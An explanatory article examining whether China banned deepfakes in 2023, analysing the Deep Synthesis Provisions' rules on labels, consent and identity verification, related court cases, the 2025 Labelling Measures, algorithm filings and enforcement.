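# Did China ban deepfakes in 2023? What the Deep Synthesis Provisions say

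## The rules China issued and the claim made about them

The Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services (the Provisions) are Chinese rules for online services that use AI to generate or alter text, pictures, sound and video. They took effect on January 10, 2023. According to some headlines, China had banned deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos and recordings of people made with this technology.

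China did not ban deepfakes in 2023. A ban here means a rule that forbids making or sharing deepfakes even when they carry a label, the person shown has agreed and nothing else about them is unlawful, and no article of the Provisions does that. A company may offer face swapping or voice imitation, and its users may publish the results, subject to conditions on labels, consent and verified identity. The Provisions do forbid certain uses, including fake news, and some of these prohibitions are broad. The English text in AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), a copy in an online archive of AI policy documents, prohibits activities that "harm the image of the nation".

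### Who issued the Provisions, and their legal rank

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the Ministry of Public Security issued the Provisions together. The CAC, China's internet regulator, led the work. It was founded in 2014 and has always dealt mainly with online content. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) describes it as one organisation with two nameplates, because it sits inside the Communist Party's bureaucracy and also has an identity within the government.

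The CAC published a draft under its own name on January 28, 2022. According to the official Chinese text, *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (国家互联网信息办公室, the CAC's Chinese name, 2022), the CAC adopted the Provisions at a meeting on November 3, 2022, and the heads of the three bodies issued them as Order No. 12 on November 25. The text appeared on the CAC's website on December 11, according to a law firm's briefing, Rahmat Lim's *China seeks to regulate deep synthesis services and technology* (2023). A news story from December 2022 and one from January 2023 therefore concern the same document, with no stricter rules issued in between.

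The Provisions are departmental rules, not a law in the strict sense. In China, the national legislature passes laws, the State Council (the central government's cabinet) makes administrative regulations, and individual ministries and agencies make departmental rules, which rank below both. The CAC and three other bodies treated the Provisions as departmental rules in March 2025, when they issued the Labelling Measures, a set of rules on marking AI-generated content. Article 1 of the Chinese text, 国家互联网信息办公室's *人工智能生成合成内容标识办法* (2025), cites the Provisions in a list of "laws, administrative regulations and departmental rules" on which the Measures are based.

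Because of this rank, a law or administrative regulation that provides otherwise takes precedence over the Provisions under Article 2, and Article 22 sets no fines of its own but refers violations to penalties elsewhere in Chinese law.

### Deepfakes and deep synthesis

A deepfake is a realistic video, image or audio recording, either synthetic or altered, that shows a person doing or saying something they did not. The word combines "deep learning", the machine-learning method behind most deepfakes, and "fake". Sheehan traces it to the username of a Reddit poster who, in late 2017, used AI to put female celebrities' faces onto performers in adult films. In *Deepfake*, a survey of research in English and Chinese, Altuncu, Franqueira and Li (2022) associate the term with both wholly synthetic media and manipulated recordings.

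Chinese speakers commonly call deepfakes *huanlian*, "changing faces", according to *Huanlian, or changing faces* (2021), a study of deepfakes on Chinese platforms. The more formal term is 深度伪造 (*shendu weizao*), roughly "deep forgery". The drafters of the Provisions could have used it but chose 深度合成 (*shendu hecheng*), "deep synthesis". The formal term has stayed in use, and 张 and 肖 (2025) use it throughout *深度伪造与国际政治的新图像时代*, an article on images in international politics.

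Article 23 defines deep synthesis technology as the use of deep learning, virtual reality and other generative algorithms to make text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes or other online information. Six groups of technologies follow, and the list is open-ended ("including but not limited to"):

1. Text: writing passages, changing the style of a text, question-and-answer dialogue.
2. Speech: turning text into speech, converting one voice into another, editing the qualities of a voice.
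3. Other sound: generating music, editing background sound.
4. Faces and bodies in images and video: generating faces, swapping them, editing personal attributes, manipulating expressions or gestures.
5. Everything else in images and video: generating, enhancing or repairing pictures.
6. Digital characters and virtual scenes: 3D reconstruction, digital simulation.

Article 23 lists face swapping as one example in one of its six groups of technologies. Most deepfakes would come under the groups for speech or for faces and bodies, and perhaps a few under digital characters. Even in those groups, much of what the article covers deceives nobody. A program that reads a news bulletin aloud in a synthetic voice is deep synthesis, and so is one that sharpens an old photograph. 段, 徐 and 王 (2022), of the law firm Han Kun, matched the listed technologies to existing or expected products in *虚拟数字人系列之六*,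 a guide to the draft for companies that make virtual humans. Their examples were AI writing and painting, virtual boyfriends and girlfriends who chat, concerts by virtual idols, and performances by digital doubles of the dead.

The Provisions put deepfakes in the same legal category as chatbot answers, and inclusion in that category does not outlaw anything. OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after the three bodies signed the Provisions, and Sheehan points out that the wording on text content already covered such tools. Generative AI applications still multiplied in China in 2023, and when regulators wrote separate rules for them that July, they told providers to keep meeting their existing duties under the Provisions. Regulators thus treated deep synthesis as something to supervise. They have reason to treat a fake video of a real person more strictly than a chatbot's answer, and the Provisions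 do so in places.

Article 2 applies the Provisions to the use of deep synthesis technology to provide internet information services within China. Most of the duties fall on service providers, the organisations and individuals who offer the tools.

### From a face swap to a party directive

In February 2019 an internet user who called himself "Face Change Bro" (换脸哥) posted a clip from *Legend of the Condor Heroes*, a 1994 television drama. He had replaced the face of the actress Athena Chu with that of a younger star, Yang Mi. The clip spread at once, and a related hashtag on Weibo, a Chinese social network, drew more than 120 million views, according to the South China Morning Post's *China is waking up to the problem of deepfakes*. Some viewers joked that the fake Yang Mi acted better than the real one, while others worried about what the technique could do to ordinary people's lives. Sheehan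 writes that within two days the man had taken the video down and apologised, and he asked everyone to respect copyright and people's rights in their own likeness.

China had no law specifically on deepfakes at that point, though a lawyer in a video from the state outlet Beijing News thought such clips could already infringe a person's rights to image and reputation. The legislature moved quickly, and in April 2019 a subcommittee working on the Civil Code announced a clause against infringing someone's likeness by "using information technology fabrication", explaining that "some ministries" had raised the problem of face swapping. The clause prohibits making a fake only when it infringes a person's rights.

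Zao, an app from a company owned by the dating and live-streaming firm Momo, appeared at the end of August 2019. It took a single portrait of a user and, within seconds, put their face onto an actor's in well-known film scenes. MIT Technology Review reported that within two days it was the most downloaded free entertainment app in Apple's Chinese store. It drew anger just as quickly, mostly over privacy. As the Los Angeles Times reported in *China's red-hot face-swapping app provokes privacy concern* (2019), an early user agreement gave the app "free, irrevocable, permanent, transferable, and relicense-able" rights to whatever people uploaded. Zao changed the terms within days, but its rating still sank to 1.9 stars out of five. WeChat, China's largest messaging app, which belongs to Tencent, blocked links to the service, citing security risks.

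Journalists asked the CAC's deputy director about regulating Zao, and that November the CAC, the Ministry of Culture and Tourism and the National Radio and Television Administration issued rules on online audio and video services. These 2019 audiovisual rules took effect on January 1, 2020, three years before the Provisions. In published answers to reporters, the CAC gave "deepfakes" (深度伪造) as one reason for the rules, saying the technology could concentrate and amplify risks to national security, social stability and individual rights (国家互联网信息办公室, 2019).

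The Chinese text of 国家互联网信息办公室's *网络音视频信息服务管理规定* (2019) already contains much of what headlines later presented as new. Article 11 required platforms and users to conspicuously label "non-genuine" audio or video that they made or spread using deep learning, virtual reality or similar technology. It also banned using such technology for fake news. Platforms had to verify users' identities before letting them post, run security assessments before launching some new services, use tools to detect non-genuine material, and correct rumours spread with fake images or recordings.

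Article 12 is the most useful for deciding whether China banned deepfakes, because it treats illegal material and unlabeled synthetic material differently. When a platform found illegal material, it had to stop transmitting it, take measures such as deletion, and report to the authorities. It also had to stop transmitting any synthetic material it found without the required label, but could resume once the label was added. A regulator trying to eliminate deepfakes is unlikely to have let platforms resume transmitting them.

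Sheehan thinks the 2019 rules were probably a "slapdash response" to the outcry over Zao, and vague about which applications they covered and how to label content. Meanwhile, the CAC was preparing something more thorough. Early in 2019 it had asked an industry alliance to set up a technical committee on AI and online content, and in January 2020 the committee began to collect examples from companies of software for making and detecting deepfakes.

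The political instruction came on December 7, 2020, in the party Central Committee's plan for a "rule of law society" in the years 2020 to 2025. The plan names deepfakes in a long list of internet matters that needed rules. *中共中央制定完善对网络直播、自媒体等业态规范管理办法*, from the Hong Kong news service 阿思达克, reproduced the sentence from the state news agency Xinhua. It calls for measures for the "规范管理" (regulation and management) of live-streaming, self-published media and other new formats, and of new technologies such as recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The sentence uses the same term for deepfakes as for live-streaming and recommendation algorithms, which China did not go on to ban.

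### How "deep synthesis" replaced "deepfake"

By early 2020, companies with plans for AI-generated media could see regulation coming and had reason to fear it would be heavy. One of them was Tencent, which had streaming services, a film studio and a large games business as well as WeChat. In May 2020 its in-house think tank, Tencent Research Institute, published a report and in the title called 2020 the first year of deep synthesis as a commercial technology.

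The institute's researchers first objected to the word "deepfake". They argued that using it for all AI-generated content was "amateur and unscientific" and stigmatized the whole technology, and they proposed "deep synthesis" as a neutral term. Their report describes uses in entertainment, education and healthcare. It also covers fraud, misinformation and election interference, as well as American and European bills against deepfakes. The researchers accepted that some regulation might prove necessary, but they assured readers that deep synthesis "won't erode truth in society" and warned governments not to rush.

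In July 2020 Tencent's research institute (腾讯研究院) published *AI深度合成”首次纳入民法典,一文解读趋势、前景与治理* (2020), which said that "AI deep synthesis" had entered the Civil Code for the first time, though the likeness clause, as the drafters had announced it, used the word "fabrication". The same month, Hao (2020), in *The owner of WeChat thinks deepfakes could actually be good*, reported on a Tencent white paper that called the technology "highly creative and groundbreaking" and urged regulators to "be prudent".

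The party's December 2020 directive still used the term "deepfakes". Thirteen months later, the CAC's draft used "deep synthesis" in the title and throughout, and the final version kept the term. The word 深度伪造 ("deepfake") does not appear in the Provisions. Sheehan found it only in an accompanying article, which explains that the rules respond to the Central Committee's call to deal with deepfakes.

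No published evidence settles whether Tencent got its preferred term, "deep synthesis", into Chinese regulation. According to Sheehan, the term had never appeared in Chinese state media before the institute's report, which is consistent with Tencent's influence. The summary of Sheehan's paper describes Chinese technology companies as "successfully nudging" regulators towards the term. The detailed account later in the paper is more careful and a better guide, and it says that how the term got into the draft "remains a mystery". Tencent's lobbyists may have pressed for it, or it may have entered general policy discussion and reached the drafters that way.

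If Tencent did have influence, it may not have got quite what it wanted. Regulators had been concerned with deepfakes, mainly face swaps. The institute's report promoted a much larger field, and the CAC ended up regulating all of it, including text generators and photo repair. Sheehan allows that the CAC may have planned broad rules anyway, but suggests the report may have helped produce a regulation that was "more far-reaching—if somewhat less severe".

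## What the rules require on labels, consent and identity

Suppose a company in China runs a face-swapping app. A user uploads a photograph of a famous actor, and the app puts his face onto the hero of an old film. The user wants to post this deepfake on a video platform. Under the Provisions, the company is the service provider and the user is a service user. She can lawfully post the clip if she and the company meet the conditions on identity, consent and labels, and if Article 6 does not forbid that use.

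### Before the user makes anything

The company's duties begin before it has any users. Because its tools edit faces, Article 15 requires a security assessment. The company may do this itself or have a professional body do it. Articles 19 and 20 add a filing and a further assessment for services with "public opinion properties or capacity for social mobilization", in AGORA's translation. The Provisions do not define that phrase, which could plausibly cover any app that lets people reach a large audience. Under Article 19, the company files according to China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms and must then display its filing number, but the article does not mention a licence.

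Under Article 10, the company must also review both what users enter and what the app produces, using software or human reviewers. It must keep a database of features for recognising illegal and "negative" information and report any it finds to the authorities. It can also warn users or close their accounts.

When a user signs up, Article 9 requires the company to verify their real identity, for instance through a mobile number, an identity card number or the state's online verification service. The company may not offer publication services to anyone it has not verified. The article does not expressly bar an unverified person from making a clip and keeping it private. But its verification requirement applies to users in general, and Article 23 counts people who only make content as users, so a cautious company would verify everyone.

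Article 9 doesn't require the app to show her name to viewers. But the company knows who she is, and it must give inspectors data and technical help under Article 21.

### The actor's consent

Article 14 matters once she uploads the actor's photograph. A provider that offers editing of faces or voices must prompt its users to notify the person they are editing and to get that person's separate consent, meaning consent to this particular use rather than to general terms. Article 14 does not require the provider to contact the actor or check that he agreed.

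According to the official Chinese text, users must do this 依法, "in accordance with law". The actor's right to refuse comes from other laws, the Civil Code and the Personal Information Protection Law, which both took effect before the CAC published a draft of the Provisions.

The clause on fabricated likenesses that lawmakers announced in 2019 became part of Article 1019 of the National People's Congress's *Civil Code of China* (2020). The legislature adopted the code on May 28, 2020, and it took effect on January 1, 2021. The article's next sentence is broader and bars anyone from making, using or publicising a person's image without consent, unless the law provides otherwise. A label is therefore no defence against a claim by the actor depicted, because the article makes no exception for labelled fakes. Article 1023 extends the protection of likeness to voices, with any necessary adjustments.

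The actor can also agree to the use, since Article 993 lets people license their likeness. If his contract with the user or the company sets no time limit, Article 1022 lets him end it at any time with reasonable notice.

Article 1020 lists the exceptions, all of which require reasonable conduct:

- using images that are already public, as far as necessary, for personal study, art appreciation, classroom teaching or research
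- making or using images that news reporting cannot avoid
- making or using images that a state body needs for its lawful duties
- making or using images that are unavoidable in showing a public place
- other acts that protect the public interest or the interests of the person shown

Article 999 separately allows reasonable use of names and likenesses in public-interest journalism. Neither article mentions parody or entertainment. The first exception covers only the use of existing public images, and a film fan's face swap creates a new one. A satirist would probably have to rely on the public interest.

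The Personal Information Protection Law, which passed on August 20, 2021 and took effect on November 1 that year, also regulates the personal data in a deepfake clip. DigiChina, a translation project at Stanford University, published an English version as *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021). In that translation, Article 28 classes biometric information as sensitive, and Article 29 requires separate consent for handling it.

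This law also has exceptions. Article 13 waives the consent requirement for reasonable handling of personal information in public-interest news reporting, and of information that is already lawfully public. Article 27 narrows the second exception considerably. Even if a famous actor's face is already lawfully public, he can refuse the handling, and the handler needs his consent if it has a major influence on his rights. A realistic fake of him doing something he never did would often have such an influence.

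Article 72 of the Personal Information Protection Law exempts individuals who handle personal information for personal or family affairs. The law therefore does not cover a man who swaps his uncle's face into a film and shows it at a family dinner, but the Civil Code may still apply, since it has no general exception for private use. The January 2022 draft of the Provisions stated that the consent rule applied unless other laws provided otherwise. The final text dropped those words, but Article 2 of the Provisions still gives laws and administrative regulations precedence, so the exceptions presumably still apply.

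### How courts have applied the consent rules

A face swap involves at least two people, the person whose face is inserted and the person whose face it replaces. Chinese courts have ruled in favor of people in both positions, on different grounds.

In a case that ended on May 19, 2023, a Chongqing court ordered a company to apologize to a man and pay him 3,000 yuan for infringing his likeness, according to a summary from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO). The company had put his portrait into its face-swapping app for paying members to use, and he had asked for more than 50,000 yuan. The summary lists three articles of the Civil Code as the relevant legislation and none from the Provisions, although the Provisions had been in force for four months by then.

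The other kind of claim appears in *涉人工智能典型案例* (2025), a set of model cases from the Beijing Internet Court. A woman named Liao made videos in the style of ancient China, and a company turned them into face-swapping templates, so that customers saw her costume, movements and lighting with another person's face. The court found no infringement of her likeness, because viewers would recognise somebody else and her make-up and clothes could be separated from her as a person. The company lost because it had processed her facial information without consent, although it argued that a third party supplied the swapping technology. China Daily's *face swapping app fined for infringements*, which appears to describe the same dispute, reported a "fine" of 3,500 yuan over two women's claims, but the money is compensation in the court's summary. In the example above, the performer who played the film's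 original hero may therefore have a claim against the company even though nobody can see his face.

Consent to one use does not cover another. In one case from the Beijing court's set, a voice actor had recorded audio for a media company. The company owned the copyright in the recordings and passed them to a software firm, which used them to build a text-to-speech product. The court held that copyright in a recording did not include the right to let others clone the speaker's voice with AI.

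Users are also responsible for their own conduct. A member of a WeChat photography group used an AI tool to turn another member's profile picture into cartoon-style images of her in revealing clothes, and posted one to the group. He had to apologise publicly and pay damages for emotional harm. Group members could recognise her, which was enough for a claim over her likeness even though the images were not realistic deepfakes.

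A company that only prompts its users can also be held liable. In another of the Beijing cases, a bookkeeping app let users create AI companions, and many built one from a public figure's name and photographs. The company classified the character, recommended it to others and had users help train it. The court treated the company as a provider of the content rather than a neutral technical service.

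On September 7, 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued guidelines for all AI disputes, including rules on face swaps and cloned voices. According to Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026), people cannot use AI to "create or distribute" recognisable replicas of others without consent. The Chinese wording, as reported in CCTV News's *最高法发文明确"AI换脸拟声"等案件裁判规则* (2026), is a little narrower. The infringement is generating an identifiable digital figure without consent and then using or publicising it. The guidelines also cover training on someone's speech to produce an identifiable imitation of their voice.

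If the actor is dead, his close relatives can sue under Article 994 of the Civil Code. Under the guidelines, courts should support such claims when an unauthorised digital double harms the actor's name, likeness or reputation. An AI provider can be liable if it receives notice of infringing output and fails to act in time.

The CAC has also proposed rules for digital virtual humans, with their own separate-consent requirement. Public consultation on the proposal closed on May 6, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China closes consultation on draft Administrative Measures* (2026).

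### The hidden mark and the conspicuous label

Article 16 requires companies to add a technical mark to everything users generate or edit with their service, and to keep logs. The mark must not affect use. Even a holiday photo that someone has sharpened with the service needs one. Article 16 does not specify what information the mark should carry.

The conspicuous label in Article 17 is for the audience, and not everything needs one. The article lists five groups of services:

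1. chatbots, writing tools and other services that simulate a person in text
2. services that synthesise or imitate voices, or significantly change a speaker's identifying features
3. services that generate, swap or manipulate faces, or manipulate gestures
4. services that create realistic immersive scenes
5. other services that generate content or significantly alter it

A company providing a service on this list must label the output only if it might confuse or mislead the public. The company must put the label in a reasonable position and use it to tell the public that the content is synthetic. For other deep synthesis services, the company need only offer a labelling function and tell users that they may use it.

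The condition about confusion matters for some products, such as an app that puts a user's face onto a cartoon potato, which probably confuses nobody. It matters much less for deepfakes, which are realistic by definition, so the actor's clip would almost certainly need a label. The Provisions don't specify how likely the confusion must be or how many people it must affect.

Article 18 forbids any organisation or individual to use technical means to delete, alter or conceal either kind of mark. Article 17 requires the company to label the content, but a user who edits out the caption before posting breaks Article 18.

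### What changed between the draft and the final text

The CAC's January 2022 draft would have treated the clip more strictly in several ways. The comparison below uses DigiChina's translation, *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022).

| | Draft, January 2022 | Final text, in force January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous label | All output of the listed services | Output of the listed services that might confuse or mislead the public |
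| Content without a required label | Provider must stop transmitting it until it has one | No such rule |
| Removing labels | No specific rule | Article 18 forbids it |
| Consent prompt | For "significant" editing of faces or voices | For any editing of faces or voices |
| Filing | All providers, within ten working days of starting the service | Providers with public opinion properties or capacity for social mobilisation, and technical supporters |
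| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in some cases | None of its own; other laws and regulations apply |

The final text is looser than the draft on labels and filing but stricter in places. It widens the consent prompt, adds the rule against removing labels, and requires providers to report illegal and negative information, where the draft only required them to deal with it.

The Provisions no longer contain the stop-transmission rule, but they do not repeal the similar one in the 2019 audiovisual rules. A platform that found the actor's clip unlabeled in 2023 would still have had reason to take it down until someone added a label.

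The draft included fines of up to 100,000 yuan, which the final rules dropped. These fines applied only where no law or administrative regulation already set a penalty, and only if the company refused to correct the problem or the circumstances were grave. They did not cover breaches of the consent or identity articles, which the draft referred to other rules that can be much harsher. Under Article 66 of the Personal Information Protection Law, a company that misuses people's faces can still be fined up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its annual revenue if the violation is grave.

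### Labels since September 2025

The Provisions left companies to work out what a label should look like and where it should go. The Labelling Measures, in force since September 1, 2025, specify much of this. Article 3 of the English version (Cyberspace Administration of China, *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence*, 2025) distinguishes explicit labels, which people can clearly perceive, from implicit labels, which are in the file's data and which people do not easily notice.

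The Measures require explicit labels for services that meet the conditions of Article 17, so it still matters whether a service could confuse the public. For the actor's clip, the company must put a prominent notice on the opening frame and another in a suitable place around the video as it plays. It may add more notices in the middle or at the end. If the user downloads the clip, the file must contain the explicit label.

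For Article 16, the Measures require an implicit label. The company must write into the file's metadata that the content is synthetic, along with the company's name or code and a number for the content. The Measures encourage digital watermarks but do not require them. The CAC told reporters this was because watermarking multimedia files was still technically difficult or might raise companies' costs.

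Article 6 of the Measures now also requires video platforms to check a file's metadata for the implicit label. If the platform finds the label, it puts a prominent notice beside the clip. If it finds none but the user declares the clip synthetic, the notice warns that the content may be AI-generated. If there is neither a label in the metadata nor a declaration, but the platform detects an explicit label or other traces of AI, it marks the clip as suspected synthetic content. Under the abandoned draft of the Provisions, the platform would have stopped transmission instead of adding a warning.

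Platforms can make mistakes when they screen for AI content. In one Beijing Internet Court case, a user posted a little over two hundred characters of advice about holiday jobs and learning to drive. The platform's software judged the post to be unlabelled AI content, so the platform hid it and barred him from posting for a day. The court accepted that platforms may screen for AI content, but found that this one had not reasonably explained its finding. It ordered the platform to restore the post and delete the record of the violation. The dispute was about the platform's contract with its users, not the Measures.

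Article 9 of the Measures also lets a company provide a clip with no explicit label if a user asks for it, for example to edit it into a longer film. The company must first make clear in its user agreement that the user must label the clip and is responsible for how she uses it. It must then keep logs, including information about who received the content, for at least six months. The article has no exception for the implicit label, so that stays in the file.

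This permission lets the user get the clip but not publish it unlabelled. Under Article 10, she must declare synthetic content when she posts it and use the platform's labelling function. The CAC also states in its answers that she must declare the content and add an explicit label before making it public.

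## What the rules forbid, and whether that amounts to a ban

The main prohibitions are in Article 6 of the Provisions. Its first paragraph bars every organisation and individual from using deep synthesis services to make, copy, publish or spread information that laws or administrative regulations prohibit. It also bars using the services for activities that they prohibit, such as endangering national security and interests, damaging the nation's image, harming the public interest, disturbing economic or social order, and infringing other people's lawful rights.

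The second paragraph bars service providers and users from using deep synthesis services to make or spread "fake news information", a term the Provisions do not define. It also requires anyone who reposts news made with deep synthesis to take it from a recognised news source. This requirement implies that some news made with the technology is lawful, for instance a bulletin with a synthetic presenter.

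The official Chinese text uses 禁止 (*jinzhi*), "prohibit", only twice, and never about deepfakes or face swaps. Both uses are in the first paragraph of Article 6 and refer to what other laws and regulations prohibit. This is only weak evidence against the claim of a ban, because Chinese rules can forbid things without that word. The Provisions also use 不得 (*bude*), "must not", in Articles 6, 9 and 18. In Article 6 it introduces the rule on fake news, which is a prohibition in its own right because it does not depend on any other law. The 2019 audiovisual rules already had a similar rule.

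Grammatically, the list gives examples of things that other laws already prohibit, so a video that embarrasses China without breaking any law should fall outside the article. But an official could read the list to mean that everything on it is illegal.

### Suspension and penalties

Article 21 lets the CAC, the telecoms regulator and the police inspect deep synthesis services. If the CAC or another responsible department finds a relatively large information security risk, it can order a company to suspend new content, new accounts or other related services until the company fixes the problem. It does not have to find a violation first. The article does not define such a risk or limit how long a suspension may last, but it also does not mention closing a service permanently.

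Under Article 22, service providers and their technical supporters (those who supply the technology behind a service) face penalties under other laws and regulations, with heavier ones if the consequences are serious. The sentence on these penalties does not mention users. Users face police penalties if their conduct breaks the rules on public order, and prosecution if it is a crime. The Provisions set no penalty for a user who only crops out a label, though the provider may still act under its user agreement.

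### The argument that the rules are a ban in effect

A critic could accept all of this and still hold that China banned deepfakes in practice. The argument would go roughly like this:

1. The categories in Article 6 are broad. Almost any unwelcome deepfake could plausibly "disturb social order" or "damage the nation's image".
2. Officials decide what falls into these categories.
3. Providers must screen what users enter and what the tools produce, and report "negative" as well as illegal information. A cautious company will block more than the law forbids.
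4. Providers may not offer publication to users they have not verified, so someone who wants to publish a risky deepfake can't use these services to do so anonymously.
5. People can therefore publish deepfakes only while officials and companies tolerate them, which is little better than a ban.

The first four steps are largely right. Henry Ajder, an adviser on synthetic media, argued a version of the second to Tech Monitor (2023). He worried most that the Communist Party would decide what counts as real or fake. He could easily imagine officials using such a law to remove genuine footage of protests by calling it synthetic, while leaving up fakes that suited them. Article 4 adds to this worry because it requires providers to keep to "the correct political direction". Sheehan classes that phrase as broad ideological guidance, separate from the specific prohibitions, but a company deciding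 what to block would probably take it into account.

The critic could add that companies need official approval, though scholars disagree about this. According to ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Angela Huyue Zhang and Matt Sheehan reached essentially opposite conclusions on whether China's registration of generative AI services is mere paperwork or a licence in practice. One episode supports the stricter view. On July 31, 2023, a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT services. 解 and 赵's *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023), from the law firm Han Kun, quotes the notice in which the store told developers that deep synthesis technology needed a licence to operate in China and referred them to the Provisions. The Provisions do not require a licence, so the requirement presumably came from other rules. They do require app stores to check security assessments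 and filings, and Article 13 lets the stores refuse or remove apps that break state rules.

The fifth step is the weak one, because Chinese officials can also order the removal of ordinary videos, songs and essays, and platforms screen those too. If official discretion over a medium amounted to a ban, China would have banned video. The premises support a narrower conclusion, that China effectively forbids deepfakes its officials find politically unacceptable.

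### What a labelling rule takes for granted

Article 17 requires providers to label face swaps that might mislead the public. This rule would make no sense if all face swaps were illegal. Neither would the rule that providers must prompt users to get a person's consent before editing their face.

The labelling rule shows that some face swaps are lawful, which is a good reply to the claim that China banned deepfakes outright. It is a weaker reply to the claim that China banned them in effect, because a government could publish such a rule and still block nearly everything.

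Regulators' stated aims give a little evidence about whether the rules amount to a ban. Global Data Review's *China cracks down on ‘deepfake’ misuse with new rules* (2022) described the purpose as managing the technology's development and reducing its risks. Article 4 ends with a call for deep synthesis services to improve, and Article 5 encourages industry bodies to set standards. However, the purposes listed in Article 1 include national security, socialist values and people's rights, but not the growth of an industry. The CAC's published answers about the 2019 audiovisual rules did mention "healthy and orderly" development, but they were referring to online audio and video generally. How regulators have acted since 2023 is better evidence than these statements.

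### Five test cases

A labelled face swap of an actor who agreed is lawful if the maker and the service meet the other conditions and the content breaks no other rule. A ban would make it illegal, so this case alone refutes the literal claim that China banned deepfakes. Someone arguing that the rules amount to a ban in practice would have to show that officials or platforms routinely stop such clips anyway.

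A face swap of a stranger who did not agree to it is generally unlawful under the Civil Code, even if it is labelled. But the code protects the person shown and does not ban face swapping itself.

The critic is mostly right about a labelled satire of a national leader. The leader will not consent, the provider's filters would probably block the request, and an official could say that the clip damages the nation's image. The label would make no difference, even though nobody would be deceived.

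The Provisions did not create the restriction on mocking China's leader, which also applies to images made without deep learning. Tech Monitor reports that Chinese censors had already suppressed memes comparing Xi Jinping to Winnie the Pooh six years earlier. The same article warned that more sophisticated versions could now lead to prison. The Provisions contain no prison terms, so a prosecutor would have to rely on some other criminal law.

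A synthetic landscape counts as deep synthesis under the Provisions, though it shows no person and so isn't a deepfake. An image of an imaginary mountain needs a hidden mark, but it needs a conspicuous label only if it might mislead the public. Posting a fabricated scene of a flood in a real town as news would break Article 6. Article 15 also requires a security assessment for tools that generate special objects or scenes that might involve national security or the nation's image.

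The Provisions cover only services, and only within China, though AGORA's English version of Article 2 omits the limit to China. A person who runs downloaded face-swapping software on her own computer and shows nobody the result provides no service, so the Provisions probably do not apply to her. Han Kun's more recent guide, 解, 任 and 周's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), likewise describes the Provisions as applying to those who provide deep synthesis services and to their technical supporters. Other laws may still apply to her, but a ban on making deepfakes as such would cover her.

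### How many algorithms companies have registered

The CAC regularly publishes lists of companies that openly offer deepfake tools, and one would expect few such companies if China had in effect banned deepfakes. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Published Fifth CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List* runs from the first list, on June 20, 2023, to the nineteenth, on October 30, 2026.

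The lists grew quickly. *China approves 487 deepfake algorithms* (Feng, 2024) reported 41 entries on the first list, 266 on the February 2024 list, 394 in April, 492 in June and 487 in August. A lawyer told Feng that registration took about two months and was becoming more efficient. Companies that do not register risk having their apps removed from app stores.

The CAC's announcements do not give a running total for deep synthesis. The best available figure is from Qian's *China’s AI Landscape*, which counted more than 6,000 records up to November 2025, but that includes a separate register of generative AI services. According to Bird & Bird's *China TMT*, the official totals for generative AI on November 1, 2025 were 611 filed services and 306 registered applications or functions. Subtracting these gives an estimate of roughly 5,000 for deep synthesis, though the two counts may not match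 exactly.

Most of these are probably not deepfake tools, despite Feng's headline. The August 2024 list included a search algorithm in WeChat and a program that helps people write documents. But it also included Baidu's generator of portrait images, and Qian found that all four of China's biggest technology companies had registered tools for generating virtual humans, probably for livestream selling. Qian also reports that dozens of cities offer companies between 500,000 and 5 million yuan for each AI model they register, which suggests that the government isn't trying to eliminate the technology.

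The register shows that companies may offer the tools, but not which requests those tools block. It also leaves out internal company systems and other uses not open to the public.

### What regulators and police act against

The published enforcement cases mostly concern deception, missing labels and missing paperwork. On September 16, 2025, the CAC published ten example cases on network security, personal data and AI. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China published typical network security cases* notes that one case involved a Zhejiang technology company and the safety assessment for deep synthesis.

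Bird & Bird describes two actions that followed in November 2025. On November 14, the CAC announced action against accounts that used AI to impersonate public figures and sell things in livestreams and short videos. Platforms had removed more than 8,700 items and dealt with more than 11,000 accounts. The CAC said the fakes misled viewers and probably involved false advertising and infringement. On November 25, it announced action against apps that had failed to add visible labels or hidden marks, or to check for them. It summoned the operators, set deadlines for corrections and had some apps removed.

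In April 2026 the CAC found that some well-known products, the video editor Jianying, the Maoxiang app and the Jimeng AI website, had not properly labelled synthetic content. GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration has lawfully dealt with websites and platforms* (2026) reports that local regulators summoned the operators, issued warnings and required corrections. It lists violations of the Cybersecurity Law, the generative AI rules and the Labelling Measures.

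Police cases mainly concern rumours. The June 2026 issue of the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026) lists five cases from Shanxi province in which people used AI to make and spread rumours. It also lists a penalty for using a fake AI-generated video of a police interview to attract customers. Courts have ordered face-swapping companies to pay compensation because they lacked consent, but did not treat face swapping as unlawful in itself.

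The broadcasting regulator's crackdown on AI alterations of classic films and television, described in the Oxford China Policy Lab's study *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), fits this pattern less well. A fan who puts a new face into an old drama could perhaps be targeted even if the video is labelled. However, the same regulator runs annual competitions for AI-made content.

These cases provide little evidence about political satire. The public doesn't see the requests that a company's filter blocks, so the narrower version of the critic's argument could be true even if there are few published cases.

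### Where labelling works and fails

OCPL found that AI companies generally labelled their tools' output during the first ten months of the Labelling Measures, but that commercial interests affected how they did so. Jimeng, which the study calls Dreamina, put visible watermarks on free users' output and sold watermark-free output to subscribers. The Measures do not specify whether a company may charge for files without a visible label. Jimeng's owner, ByteDance, also had an overseas service, Seedance 2.0, that added no watermark by default. People in China could reach it through a VPN, which disguises a user's location.

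A screenshot or a change of file format can strip out the hidden marks in a file's metadata, and sellers on the shopping site Taobao offer to remove visible watermarks. Platforms then have to rely on detection software, which does badly on partial edits such as face swaps. Commercial detectors that scored 91% on wholly AI-generated images scored 55% on real images that AI had partly changed.

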